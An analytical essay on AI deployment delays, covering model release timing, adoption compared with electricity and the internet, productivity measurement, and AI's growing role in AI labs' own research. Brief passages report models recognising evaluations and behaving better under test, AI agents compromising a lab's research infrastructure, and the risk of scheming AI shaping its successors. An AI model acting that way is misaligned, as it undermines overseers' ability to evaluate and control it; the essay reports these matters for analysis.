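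There is better evidence that developers have become more selective. In 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and restricted GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and Google gave Argon to defenders first. That same year, smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna and Gemini Flash came out in quick succession. Developers therefore seem to be cautious mostly about their strongest models and the most dangerous uses of them, which is what we would expect if delays grew with capability. But GPT-2, which was weak by later standards, was delayed longer than any other released model in the table. The length of a delay may depend more on how dangerous the developer thinks the model is at the time than on how capable it is.

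In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, and 17 of them thought companies or governments would increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them private and 20% expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or the government, or that companies might sell weaker versions. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since 182 researchers were invited and only 25 were interviewed.

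The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a model good at AI research would also help competitors. Ten researchers mentioned scarce computing power. One thought $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by selling that computing to customers for much less. Ten interviews included the opposing argument that companies need revenue and investment. One of those interviewees, a startup founder, thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because holding a model back is expensive and AI companies have to raise billions of dollars every year.

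GPT-6.2 Astra is an early test of these predictions. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI charged developers 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. A company that needed all its computing power for research would be unlikely to cut prices, although it might do so to avoid losing customers to a rival. This is only one case, and the models OpenAI kept to itself may be much better at AI research.

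Future models may also be harder to approve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when researchers were testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than with customers, so thezvi argues that similar scores on safety tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. A developer would then need to watch a model in real work for longer to be as confident in it. But a developer can also accept less confidence, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and then less reliable tests don't lengthen the delay.

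## Are people and firms taking up AI faster than before?

The adoption delay starts when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet, and much faster than factory owners took up electricity. But to find out whether delays shrink as AI becomes more capable, researchers would have to compare the uptake of weaker and stronger AI, and they have much less evidence for that comparison.

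### How long earlier technologies took

Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David (1989) used it to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. He suggested that people in 1900 might have said electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, compared the spread of electric motors through American factories with the growth of productivity. He estimated that motors supplied under 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, and found that they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The next table combines his estimate with figures for later years from Devine (1983) and from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. It counts years from 1884, about when a factory first used an electric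 motor.

| Electric motors' share of factory power | Year | Years since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1899 | 15 |
| Just over 50% | 1919 | 35 |
| About 78% | 1929 | 45 |

Electricity's delay was therefore 35 years or 45 years, depending on how much adoption counts as enough.

American manufacturers' productivity, meaning their output relative to the labour and capital they used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. They credit electricity only in part. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and hourly wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices, so employers had more reason to use labour well.

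Factory owners waited partly because their old steam-powered plants still worked and replacing them wasn't profitable. Many just added a large electric motor to turn the shafts that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came from redesigning the factory and giving each machine its own motor, but this was harder to adopt because it worked best in a new single-storey building.

Electricity is only one technology, and it may have spread unusually slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

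Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from how use of it grew afterwards. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country whose use is still rising steeply probably started late. In their 2008 draft, the growth of merchant fleets implies that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years. The method gave a plausible and precise date for only about two thirds of the combinations of country and technology. For many of the others, it gave a date more than ten years before the technology was invented.

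Newer technologies spread faster. The draft estimates that the delay between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries fell by 4.3 years for every ten years later it was invented, so two technologies invented ten years apart came into use only about 5.7 years apart. If AI followed the same trend, the delay would fall by 1.3 years during a three-year capabilities takeoff (3 × 0.43), so impact takeoff would last 1.7 years.

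There are good reasons not to apply the trend to AI in this way. It relates the lag to an invention's date rather than its capability, and it compares different inventions, such as railways and telephones, rather than weaker and stronger versions of the same one. Later technologies may have spread faster because countries were richer and news travelled faster, which would help weak and strong AI equally if both came out in the same year. The trend also can't continue forever, as Comin and Hobijn acknowledge, because the lag would reach zero.

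*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies, none of them AI, in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

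Some of these differences come from the choice of starting date. The lag for electric cars starts with a General Motors prototype in 1973, long before most drivers would have wanted one, while the lag for 4G starts with the first commercial network. Starting with GPT-2 in February 2019 instead of ChatGPT in November 2022 would add almost four years to AI's lag.

Fink and colleagues estimate the trend as a percentage, so the predicted lag never falls below zero. The lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, or 5.7% shorter among inventions since 1990. The 5.7% figure is based on only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks.

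Suppose AI's deployment delay is ten years when a three-year capabilities takeoff begins. If the delay shrinks by 1.1% a year, it falls to 9.7 years by the end, and impact takeoff lasts 2.7 years. If it shrinks by 5.7% a year, it falls to 8.4 years, and impact takeoff lasts 1.4 years. So even if the historical trend applies to AI, it could shorten takeoff only slightly or by about half, depending on which rate is used.

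These lags also don't measure how much people use a technology once it arrives. Fink and colleagues measure this separately and find that developing countries use the internet only about 44% as intensively as advanced economies do. A technology can reach a country quickly and still take a long time to change how people work there.

### Why productivity statistics react late

Official statistics can miss a technology's early effects. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that organisations have to invest in intangibles, such as new procedures and skills, before a technology pays off. National accounts mostly leave this investment out. Productivity growth therefore looks too low while organisations are investing, and too high later, when they benefit. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J.

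Suppose ten employees at the claims office handle 10,000 claims a year. In the first year with AI, two of them stop handling claims to redesign the work, and the office handles 8,000. Measured productivity falls by 20%, although the office is also producing a better way of working. In the second year, all ten return to claims and, with AI, handle 13,000. Measured productivity rises by 63% that year, but it is only 30% higher than before the office adopted AI.

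Brynjolfsson and colleagues used companies' stock-market values to estimate how much investment the official figures had missed. Investors will pay more for a company that has learned to use its computers well than the computers are worth. Including the missing investment related to computer hardware and software raised the estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

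Davidson's measure of impact takeoff is based on growth in world output. If organisations invest heavily in reorganising around AI, measured growth could rise late and then very quickly, making the takeoff look more abrupt than it was.

### How quickly AI is spreading

By February 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems such as ChatGPT every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also cite national surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64, which found that a larger share of people used AI than had used personal computers or the internet at a similar time after the first mass-market product. For AI, that product was ChatGPT.

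AI reached people faster partly because the two older technologies had already spread. Most Americans already owned a device that could run ChatGPT in a browser, while the first users of personal computers had to buy one. AI would have had this advantage however capable ChatGPT was.

Adoption also differs greatly between countries. Microsoft estimates, mostly from anonymised data on Windows users, that over half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI, compared with fewer than 10% in many lower-income countries.

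The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether they use AI in any business function, so it also counts a builder who uses a chatbot to write advertisements. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, by this broader measure, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of American firms would use AI in a little under five years.

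Figures from different questions are easy to confuse. Bengio and colleagues report that usage in the United States ranged from 18% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. If 18% was the highest rate of any sector, the average for all firms must have been lower, so these figures can't measure the same thing as the newer ones, which start at 18% of all firms. A graph combining the two would show a jump in adoption that came at least partly from the change of question.

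A count of firms that use AI also doesn't show how much each one uses it. A bank where only one employee uses AI counts the same as a bank that has handed most of its paperwork to AI, even though the deployment delay for most tasks has ended only at the second bank.

Larger companies are moving on to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

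Profits could lag behind use for the reasons that produce a J-curve. Competition might also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, so AI could have a large effect on the economy without raising profits. Since the 37% includes companies with *any* effect, it wouldn't change if all of them went from a tiny gain to a large one. The figure is therefore weak evidence that AI's effects have stopped growing.

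### More code, but not much more software

Programming shows a similar gap between using AI and benefiting from it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. At the 180% figure, each release involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

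Some of the extra code may go into larger releases, and some into experiments that nobody finishes. People may also have to revise AI-written code heavily before they can use it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to fix its documentation, formatting and quality before it was fit for a real project.

The length of the deployment delay for programming depends on which of these measures we use. AI is already writing a lot of code, but it has had much less effect on the production of software that people want.

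In the research that Bengio and colleagues review, AI usually raised productivity on particular tasks by 20% to 60% in controlled studies, but by only 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment had fallen among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in those jobs had held steady or risen.

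In a few markets, the effects came quickly. Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, one online marketplace for freelancers had 2% fewer writing jobs, and writers there earned 5.2% less a month. A customer who hires a freelancer for a single article can switch to AI for the next one without reorganising anything. These early effects were small, but they show that the delay can last only months for simple work that people buy one piece at a time.

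### Coding and healthcare

Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release, according to Bengio and colleagues. Healthcare AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use, because regulators have to approve it, clinics integrate it and physicians learn to use it.

The difference between the two sectors is less certain than these ranges suggest, because the delays are measured from different starting points. The coding figure starts at the product's release, so it leaves out the release delay. The healthcare figure starts when the AI succeeds in research, which may be well before anyone sells it. The two kinds of AI also do different amounts of the job, since a programmer can ignore an assistant's bad suggestion, while a hospital may want to rely on an AI's diagnosis.

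Adoption may be slower in other areas. Forecasters expect few self-driving vehicles even in 2030, because of cultural resistance, regulation and the infrastructure the vehicles need. Small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and equipment to deploy AI, or can't afford to connect it to their systems.

Experts disagree about whether such gaps will close. Some expect firms in slower sectors to speed up once they see what early adopters have gained, while others think adapting takes years regardless. The adoption figures so far fit both views. The first group would expect programmers' rapid adoption, but the second can reply that programmers had less to reorganise and no regulator to convince.

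In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, described by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say that the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, so the 69-year gap could be read as the deployment delay that researchers expect. On that reading, the expected delay shrank by a third from the previous year, when the gap was 104 years.

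But the survey asked respondents to consider whether full automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Both dates are therefore forecasts of capability, and the gap between them probably has more to do with the wording than with delays in adoption. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, even though AI that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues warn that rewording the same question can move the forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

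### Comparing weaker AI with stronger AI

AI could spread ten times as fast as electricity did without its deployment delay shrinking from one level of AI to the next. Suppose electricity took 35 years to reach half of its suitable uses, and every level of AI takes 3.5 years. AI would have an impact much sooner after its development than electricity did, but because the delay is constant, it wouldn't make impact takeoff faster.

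A proper test would compare different levels of AI on similar tasks. Researchers could group software tasks by how long they take a person. For each group, they would record when AI could first do the tasks reliably and more cheaply than people, and how much longer it took before AI was doing a fixed share of them, such as 25%. The table uses invented figures to show what the results might look like.

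| Time the task takes a person | AI can do it from | AI does 25% of such tasks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Month 0 | Month 24 | 24 months |
| One hour | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months |
| One day | Month 42 | Not yet by month 48 | More than 6 months |

AI's capabilities took 24 months to go from the first level to the second, but its impact took only 18 (42 − 24), so impact rose a third faster. We can't yet tell from the last row whether the delay is still falling. The delay would be eight months if AI reached the 25% mark in month 50, but 38 months if it took until month 80.

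The average delay among firms that have already adopted the newest AI can't fill this gap, because it leaves out the firms that will adopt later. Suppose half of all firms adopt any AI system after one year and the other half after five. Six years after a weak system is released, all of them have adopted it, and the average delay is three years. Two years after a strong system is released, only the fast half has adopted it, so the average is one year. The measured average falls by two thirds even though no firm has become faster.

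Researchers would also need to compare the same sectors over time. Suppose AI is useful only for coding at first, with a delay of three years. Later, AI becomes equally useful for coding and healthcare, and the delay falls from three years to two in coding and from seven to six in healthcare. The average delay across all suitable tasks has risen from three years to four, even though the delay fell in each sector. The rise in the average matters for AI's impact on the whole economy, but the fall within each sector matters more for the narrower question of whether better AI is easier to deploy.

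The list of tasks should stay the same too. If programmers write as much code as before and AI writes an equal amount that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 50% of all code but hasn't taken over any of the original work. The large rise in coding activity that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found may include a lot of this extra code.

The hardest part of measuring the delay may be deciding when AI becomes able to do a task. Benchmarks give a date, but Bengio and colleagues point out that test problems leave out much of what makes real software work difficult, such as missing information and the need to coordinate with others. Suppose weak AI passes a benchmark 18 months before it can do the real work, while stronger AI passes a harder one only six months before. Researchers who measured the delay from the benchmark date would find that it had fallen by a year, but only because the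 harder benchmark was a better guide to ability.

Firms may also start using AI for an easier task only when stronger AI arrives. In the table, AI that can do one-hour tasks appears in month 24, just as AI reaches 25% of the ten-minute tasks. If firms had ignored the weaker AI until then and used the new one for both kinds of work, the delay for ten-minute tasks would still be 24 months, but we couldn't infer from it how long firms would have taken to adopt the weaker AI by itself. Researchers would need to know which model each firm was using, but suppliers often change the model inside a product without their customers noticing.

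### Why AI companies' revenue can't settle the question

AI companies' revenue is easier to find than data on individual tasks, but rapid revenue growth doesn't necessarily mean that delays are shrinking. Revenue also rises when models become more useful, even if customers take as long as ever to adopt them.

A constant delay in adoption lowers AI companies' revenue but doesn't slow its growth. Suppose their potential revenue, which is what they would earn if every customer adopted their models immediately, triples each year. If customers always take two years to adopt, actual revenue equals potential revenue from two years earlier. That is a ninth of current potential revenue, but it also triples each year.

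If the delay falls by half a year for each year of AI progress, impact rises twice as fast as capabilities, so revenue grows ninefold each year instead of threefold. But revenue would also grow ninefold with a constant delay if potential revenue grew ninefold. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how fast potential revenue is growing, which nobody can observe directly.

Falling prices make revenue even harder to interpret. A company that sells a million completed tasks at $3 each earns $3 million. If it cuts the price to $1 and customers buy two million, its revenue falls by a third, to $2 million, even though AI is doing twice as much work. The extra work doesn't prove that the delay has shrunk either, because the lower price may have made AI worth using for tasks that used to be cheaper to give to a person.

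## Is AI put to work sooner inside the companies that build it?

An AI company can start using a new model as soon as it works, so deployment delays are probably shortest in its own research. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that AI's impact there should keep pace with its capabilities, because AI research is less regulated than most of the economy and AI companies have a strong incentive to use their models to build better ones.

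Being its own customer also helps an AI company put a model to work sooner. The insurance claims office had to sign a contract with its supplier, connect the system to its records and train its staff. An AI company needs no contract, and its engineers already know the model's weaknesses and can rewrite the tools around it. Mistakes are often less serious too, because a failed experiment may waste only computing time, while a wrongly refused claim can end in court.

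Davidson expects AI to be able to automate AI research before it can automate the wider economy, so takeoff within AI research would start earlier and probably last longer. He gives a 30% chance that AI will go from being able to automate 20% of AI research to all of it in under three years, and a 70% chance that this will take under ten. For the whole economy, he gives 50% and 80%.

### Who gets a new model first

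*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), an analysis for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them, and that a growing number may never be released. Staff may also get a version with fewer safeguards and more permissions than customers get, so the same model can be more useful inside the company than outside.

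Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview in their research before customers had it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026 the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much the model had increased their output. The first outside organisations got access in April.

Anthropic may never release some of its other models. In August 2026, it had no plan to release an internal model called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the difference at about 1.5 points on Anthropic's own capability index, with wide error bars, and adds that the model hadn't completed the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic may have thought that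 such a small improvement didn't justify a launch.

### How much AI research AI does

The table shows how much work AI does at three companies. The companies produced all of these figures themselves.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Google's new code that AI writes | Not given | Over 25% (2024) |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
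| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Hours that AI agents work for each hour of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's main code base rose from a few percent to over 80% in about 15 months, after the company launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The deployment delay for any one kind of coding was probably much shorter than 15 months, because Claude couldn't have written 80% of Anthropic's code at launch. Its abilities and its use rose together, as Davidson's forecast would suggest, but the figures don't show how far its use lagged behind its abilities.

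Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the work, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. That is level 4 on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic uses, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development is at level 3 or above, which includes work that AI does under close human direction, but none has reached level 5. Anthropic based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so they depend on how well those records show who did what.

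The index measures who does the work, not how quickly the research advances. Ghaffary still calls it "the clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans still intervened at least once in over half of the tasks it completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours.

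eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 hours of agent work show how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. If three agents each spend a day on an approach that fails, that still counts as three days of work.

According to OpenAI's figures, its researchers' use of coding agents was growing faster than its other teams' use, and by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The other teams presumably have access to similar models, so early access alone can't explain the difference. Research may contain more work that current agents can do, or researchers may be quicker to change how they work.

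### Why research has sped up less than coding

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Writing from outside the company, Todd similarly concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI researchers have become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration in AI progress.

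The effect seems bigger in other figures from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the March poll, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. More code isn't necessarily more useful code, and people judge their own speed poorly, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did. METR (2026), reviewing one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, recommended that the company survey more people, change how it frames the questions and offer more detailed answer options.

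Kwa, a researcher at METR, still concludes from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher produces (Kwa 2026). He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, the company's research may not move twice as fast overall, because some steps don't depend on how much each researcher produces.

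Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four to write the code, two to review it and four to wait for experiments to run. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, that step takes half a week and the project takes six and a half, so the whole project is only about 1.5 times as fast. If there is also more code to read and review takes three weeks, the project takes seven and a half weeks and is only about 1.3 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole process.

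At Anthropic, human code review has already become one of those steps. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need a full working day to read eight times as much. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. In a test on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website.

Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its research and engineering agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time in August 2026. According to Mint, one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated checks, and people look at only about 50 of the most serious. Human review therefore doesn't slow the agents much, but Anthropic depends on AI to choose what people see.

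Human code review counts as part of the deployment delay only once AI can review code as well as people do. While AI still misses mistakes that a person would catch, the company is waiting for a better model, and the delay for that task hasn't started. If the company still requires human approval once AI is good enough, the delay is due to caution.

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson had already warned that human approval could hold back AI research, even if AI came up with ideas 100 times as fast as people. He thought the strongest objection to AI greatly speeding up research was that experiments are slow and expensive, but he didn't consider it decisive. AI could find bugs before an experiment starts, or stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear. It could also look for improvements that don't need large experiments, such as better ways to prompt a model. Better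 AI may therefore cut some of the time spent waiting for experiments, as well as the time spent coding.

Choosing what to work on is harder to speed up. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 51%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. AI may therefore be useful for rescuing a stuck project long before a company can trust it to direct one.

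Experts disagree about where AI's growing role in research will lead. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers saw it as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that ability tests can't settle this, because they may not reflect how much work companies have actually automated. They suggest tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. A rising share could mean that computers are replacing researchers, but it could also mean that a company is spending more on computing just to train larger models.

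### When companies delay their own use

Internal delays can also grow as models become more dangerous. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. On 7 August, when early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required its researchers to run the model only in higher-security environments.

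In the following week, the computing power OpenAI allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount for other models rose by 17%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers seem to have mostly switched to weaker models instead of stopping work.

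The figures cover reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, not the use of Astra as a research assistant, so they don't show how long the restrictions delayed Astra's help with research. They do suggest that such a delay might set a company back by less than its full length, because researchers can fall back on the previous model. During the 11-day halt in September, when OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in-house, researchers had less to fall back on.

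Delays like these could become routine. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test their most advanced systems for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals the company doesn't share, before staff use them. They also recommend limiting which employees can use each system and setting up a board to oversee internal deployment. They recommend these steps because a scheming AI could influence the design of its successors if a company used it in research. The steps take time, and because they apply to the most capable systems, they would make internal delays grow with capability.

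### The incentive to keep the best model for research

A company that starts using its own AI models sooner may also have a reason to delay their use by others. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so automating their work could give the leading company a growing advantage. It might then reduce outside access to its models to protect its lead. Scarce computing power adds to this incentive.

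Suppose a chip earns $20,000 a year when a company uses it to serve customers. In the first year after the company builds a model that is good at research, using the same chip for research brings progress worth $50,000, so the company keeps the model to itself. As discoveries get harder, the value of that progress falls to $30,000 in the second year and $10,000 in the third, when serving customers becomes more profitable.

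How soon that happens depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. In his talk, Davidson imagined an AI researcher that doubles the efficiency of its own algorithms by writing three papers in three months, so the company can run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. In Epoch AI's data on image-recognition algorithms, each doubling took slightly less than twice the effort of the one before, which is close to the borderline between speeding up and slowing down. It is therefore unclear whether the incentive to keep models private would fade within months or last for years.

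Most of the 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected this kind of secrecy to increase. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Ten joined the study through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Claude sorted the answers about public and private deployment into categories, so those results depend partly on an AI's reading of the transcripts.

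Six interviews included the worry that outsiders would misuse the models or copy their abilities, which would give companies a reason to keep the models to themselves, besides competition and scarce computing power. Seven included the possibility that a government would stop companies from doing this, and one researcher predicted that the FBI would raid the companies. Three included doubts that secrets would last, since employees change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries.

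A researcher at a leading AI company gave a more commercial argument for releasing models. AI companies know far less about other fields than about their own, so they can gain more by selling to people who do know those fields than by automating everything themselves. A hospital, for example, may find uses for a model that its developer would not think of. This argument weakens if the model becomes good enough to learn those fields by itself.

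One PhD student expected companies to keep their largest model private and sell smaller ones trained on its outputs. Customers would then keep getting new models but would wait longer and longer for the strongest abilities.

If companies do hold back their best models, they could release several at once when the research advantage ends. Suppose a company builds a strong model in January 2030 and a much stronger one in December 2031, then releases both in January 2032. The release delay falls from 24 months to one, so customers get almost two years of progress at once. Davidson thinks impact takeoff could be extremely fast if companies suddenly start trying to deploy superhuman AI after holding it back.

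He also gives reasons such a burst might be smaller. Even a company that put research first would probably sell AI for the easiest and most profitable uses, to earn money and attract investment. Other companies might specialise in building AI for the wider economy, and their customers wouldn't have to wait for the leading company. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that, for now, commercial pressure can outweigh the incentive to keep a useful research model private.

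A burst of releases would also end only the delay before release. Some customers would still take years longer than others to adopt the new models, so AI would affect the economy more gradually than the models were released.

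## Could aligned superhuman AI remove the remaining delays?

Even after a developer releases a powerful model, regulators, employers and workers can delay its use. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that superhuman AI, meaning AI that clearly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might overcome these barriers quickly and legitimately. For example, an aligned AI might convince regulators, in good faith, to allow its wider use so that it can cure diseases. He gives this as a reason to doubt his forecast of a slow impact takeoff, but he doesn't estimate how much time it would save.

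Superhuman AI could shorten impact takeoff substantially. In the slowest of the earlier examples, AI did 20% of cognitive tasks in 2032 and all of them in 2042, nine years after developers built 100%-AI. If superhuman AI arrived a year after 100%-AI, roughly as Davidson expects, and cleared the remaining obstacles in two more years, AI would do all cognitive tasks in 2036. Impact takeoff would then last four years instead of ten.

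### What faster thinking can and can't shorten

Two years may be too optimistic, because people and institutions wouldn't speed up along with AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine technology advancing ten times as fast while people stay the same. They compare this to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A president's four-year term would span 40 years of progress at the old rate.

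| Step | What AI could do quickly | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Analyse old records and design better tests | Waiting to see how patients or customers fare |
| Designing a product | Write software and adapt it to each workplace | Making and installing equipment |
| Negotiating | Find terms that suit both sides | Getting people to trust and approve the terms |
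| Retraining staff | Tutor each person individually | Learning and practice |
| Compensating people who lose | Work out who loses and how much | Passing a law to pay for it |
| Building factories | Draw up plans and permit applications | Construction |

Negotiations often fail because neither side will reveal its secrets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that each side could send an AI delegate that knows that side's secrets. The delegates would work out a deal, report only its terms and forget everything else.

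Better deals might also reduce workers' resistance. The strong AI system at the insurance claims office saved $200,000 a month. If it replaced 20 employees who each earned $5,000 a month, the office could keep paying their full wages and still save $100,000 a month. An AI could draft this offer in seconds, but the employees would have to believe the payments would continue.

The law sets some waiting periods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may be one reason its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. AI could write an amendment to shorten the notice period, but legislators would still have to vote on it. If they refused, AI couldn't bring forward the election that could replace them.

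AI that could end deployment delays may itself be adopted slowly, because officials may not be able to use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in 2025, American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Others may distrust AI's advice, or follow it only when they already agree.

### From designing a drug to treating patients

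Developing a new drug involves cognitive, physical and legal delays. A clinical trial postpones AI's impact on health, even though it delays the drug rather than the AI that designed it.

| Stage | Recent duration (years) | Illustration with superhuman AI (years) | Main reason for the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | 4.5 | 0.5 | Laboratory and animal tests |
| Phase I trial, for safety and dose | 2.3 | 0.5 | Watching for side effects |
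| Phase II trial, for early signs of benefit | 3.6 | 1.0 | Treating patients |
| Phase III trial, for proof of benefit | 3.3 | 1.5 | Recruiting and treating more patients |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 0.2 | Notice periods and meetings |
| Total | 15.0 | 3.7 | |

The figures for trials and review come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020. The discovery figure is an estimate by Alex Zhavoronkov, the founder of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine. He claims that using AI and doing the research in China can already cut this stage to 9–12 months, according to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026). The durations with superhuman AI are guesses, but three years for trials is plausible. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports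 that one drug, adagrasib, completed clinical development in 2.9 years.

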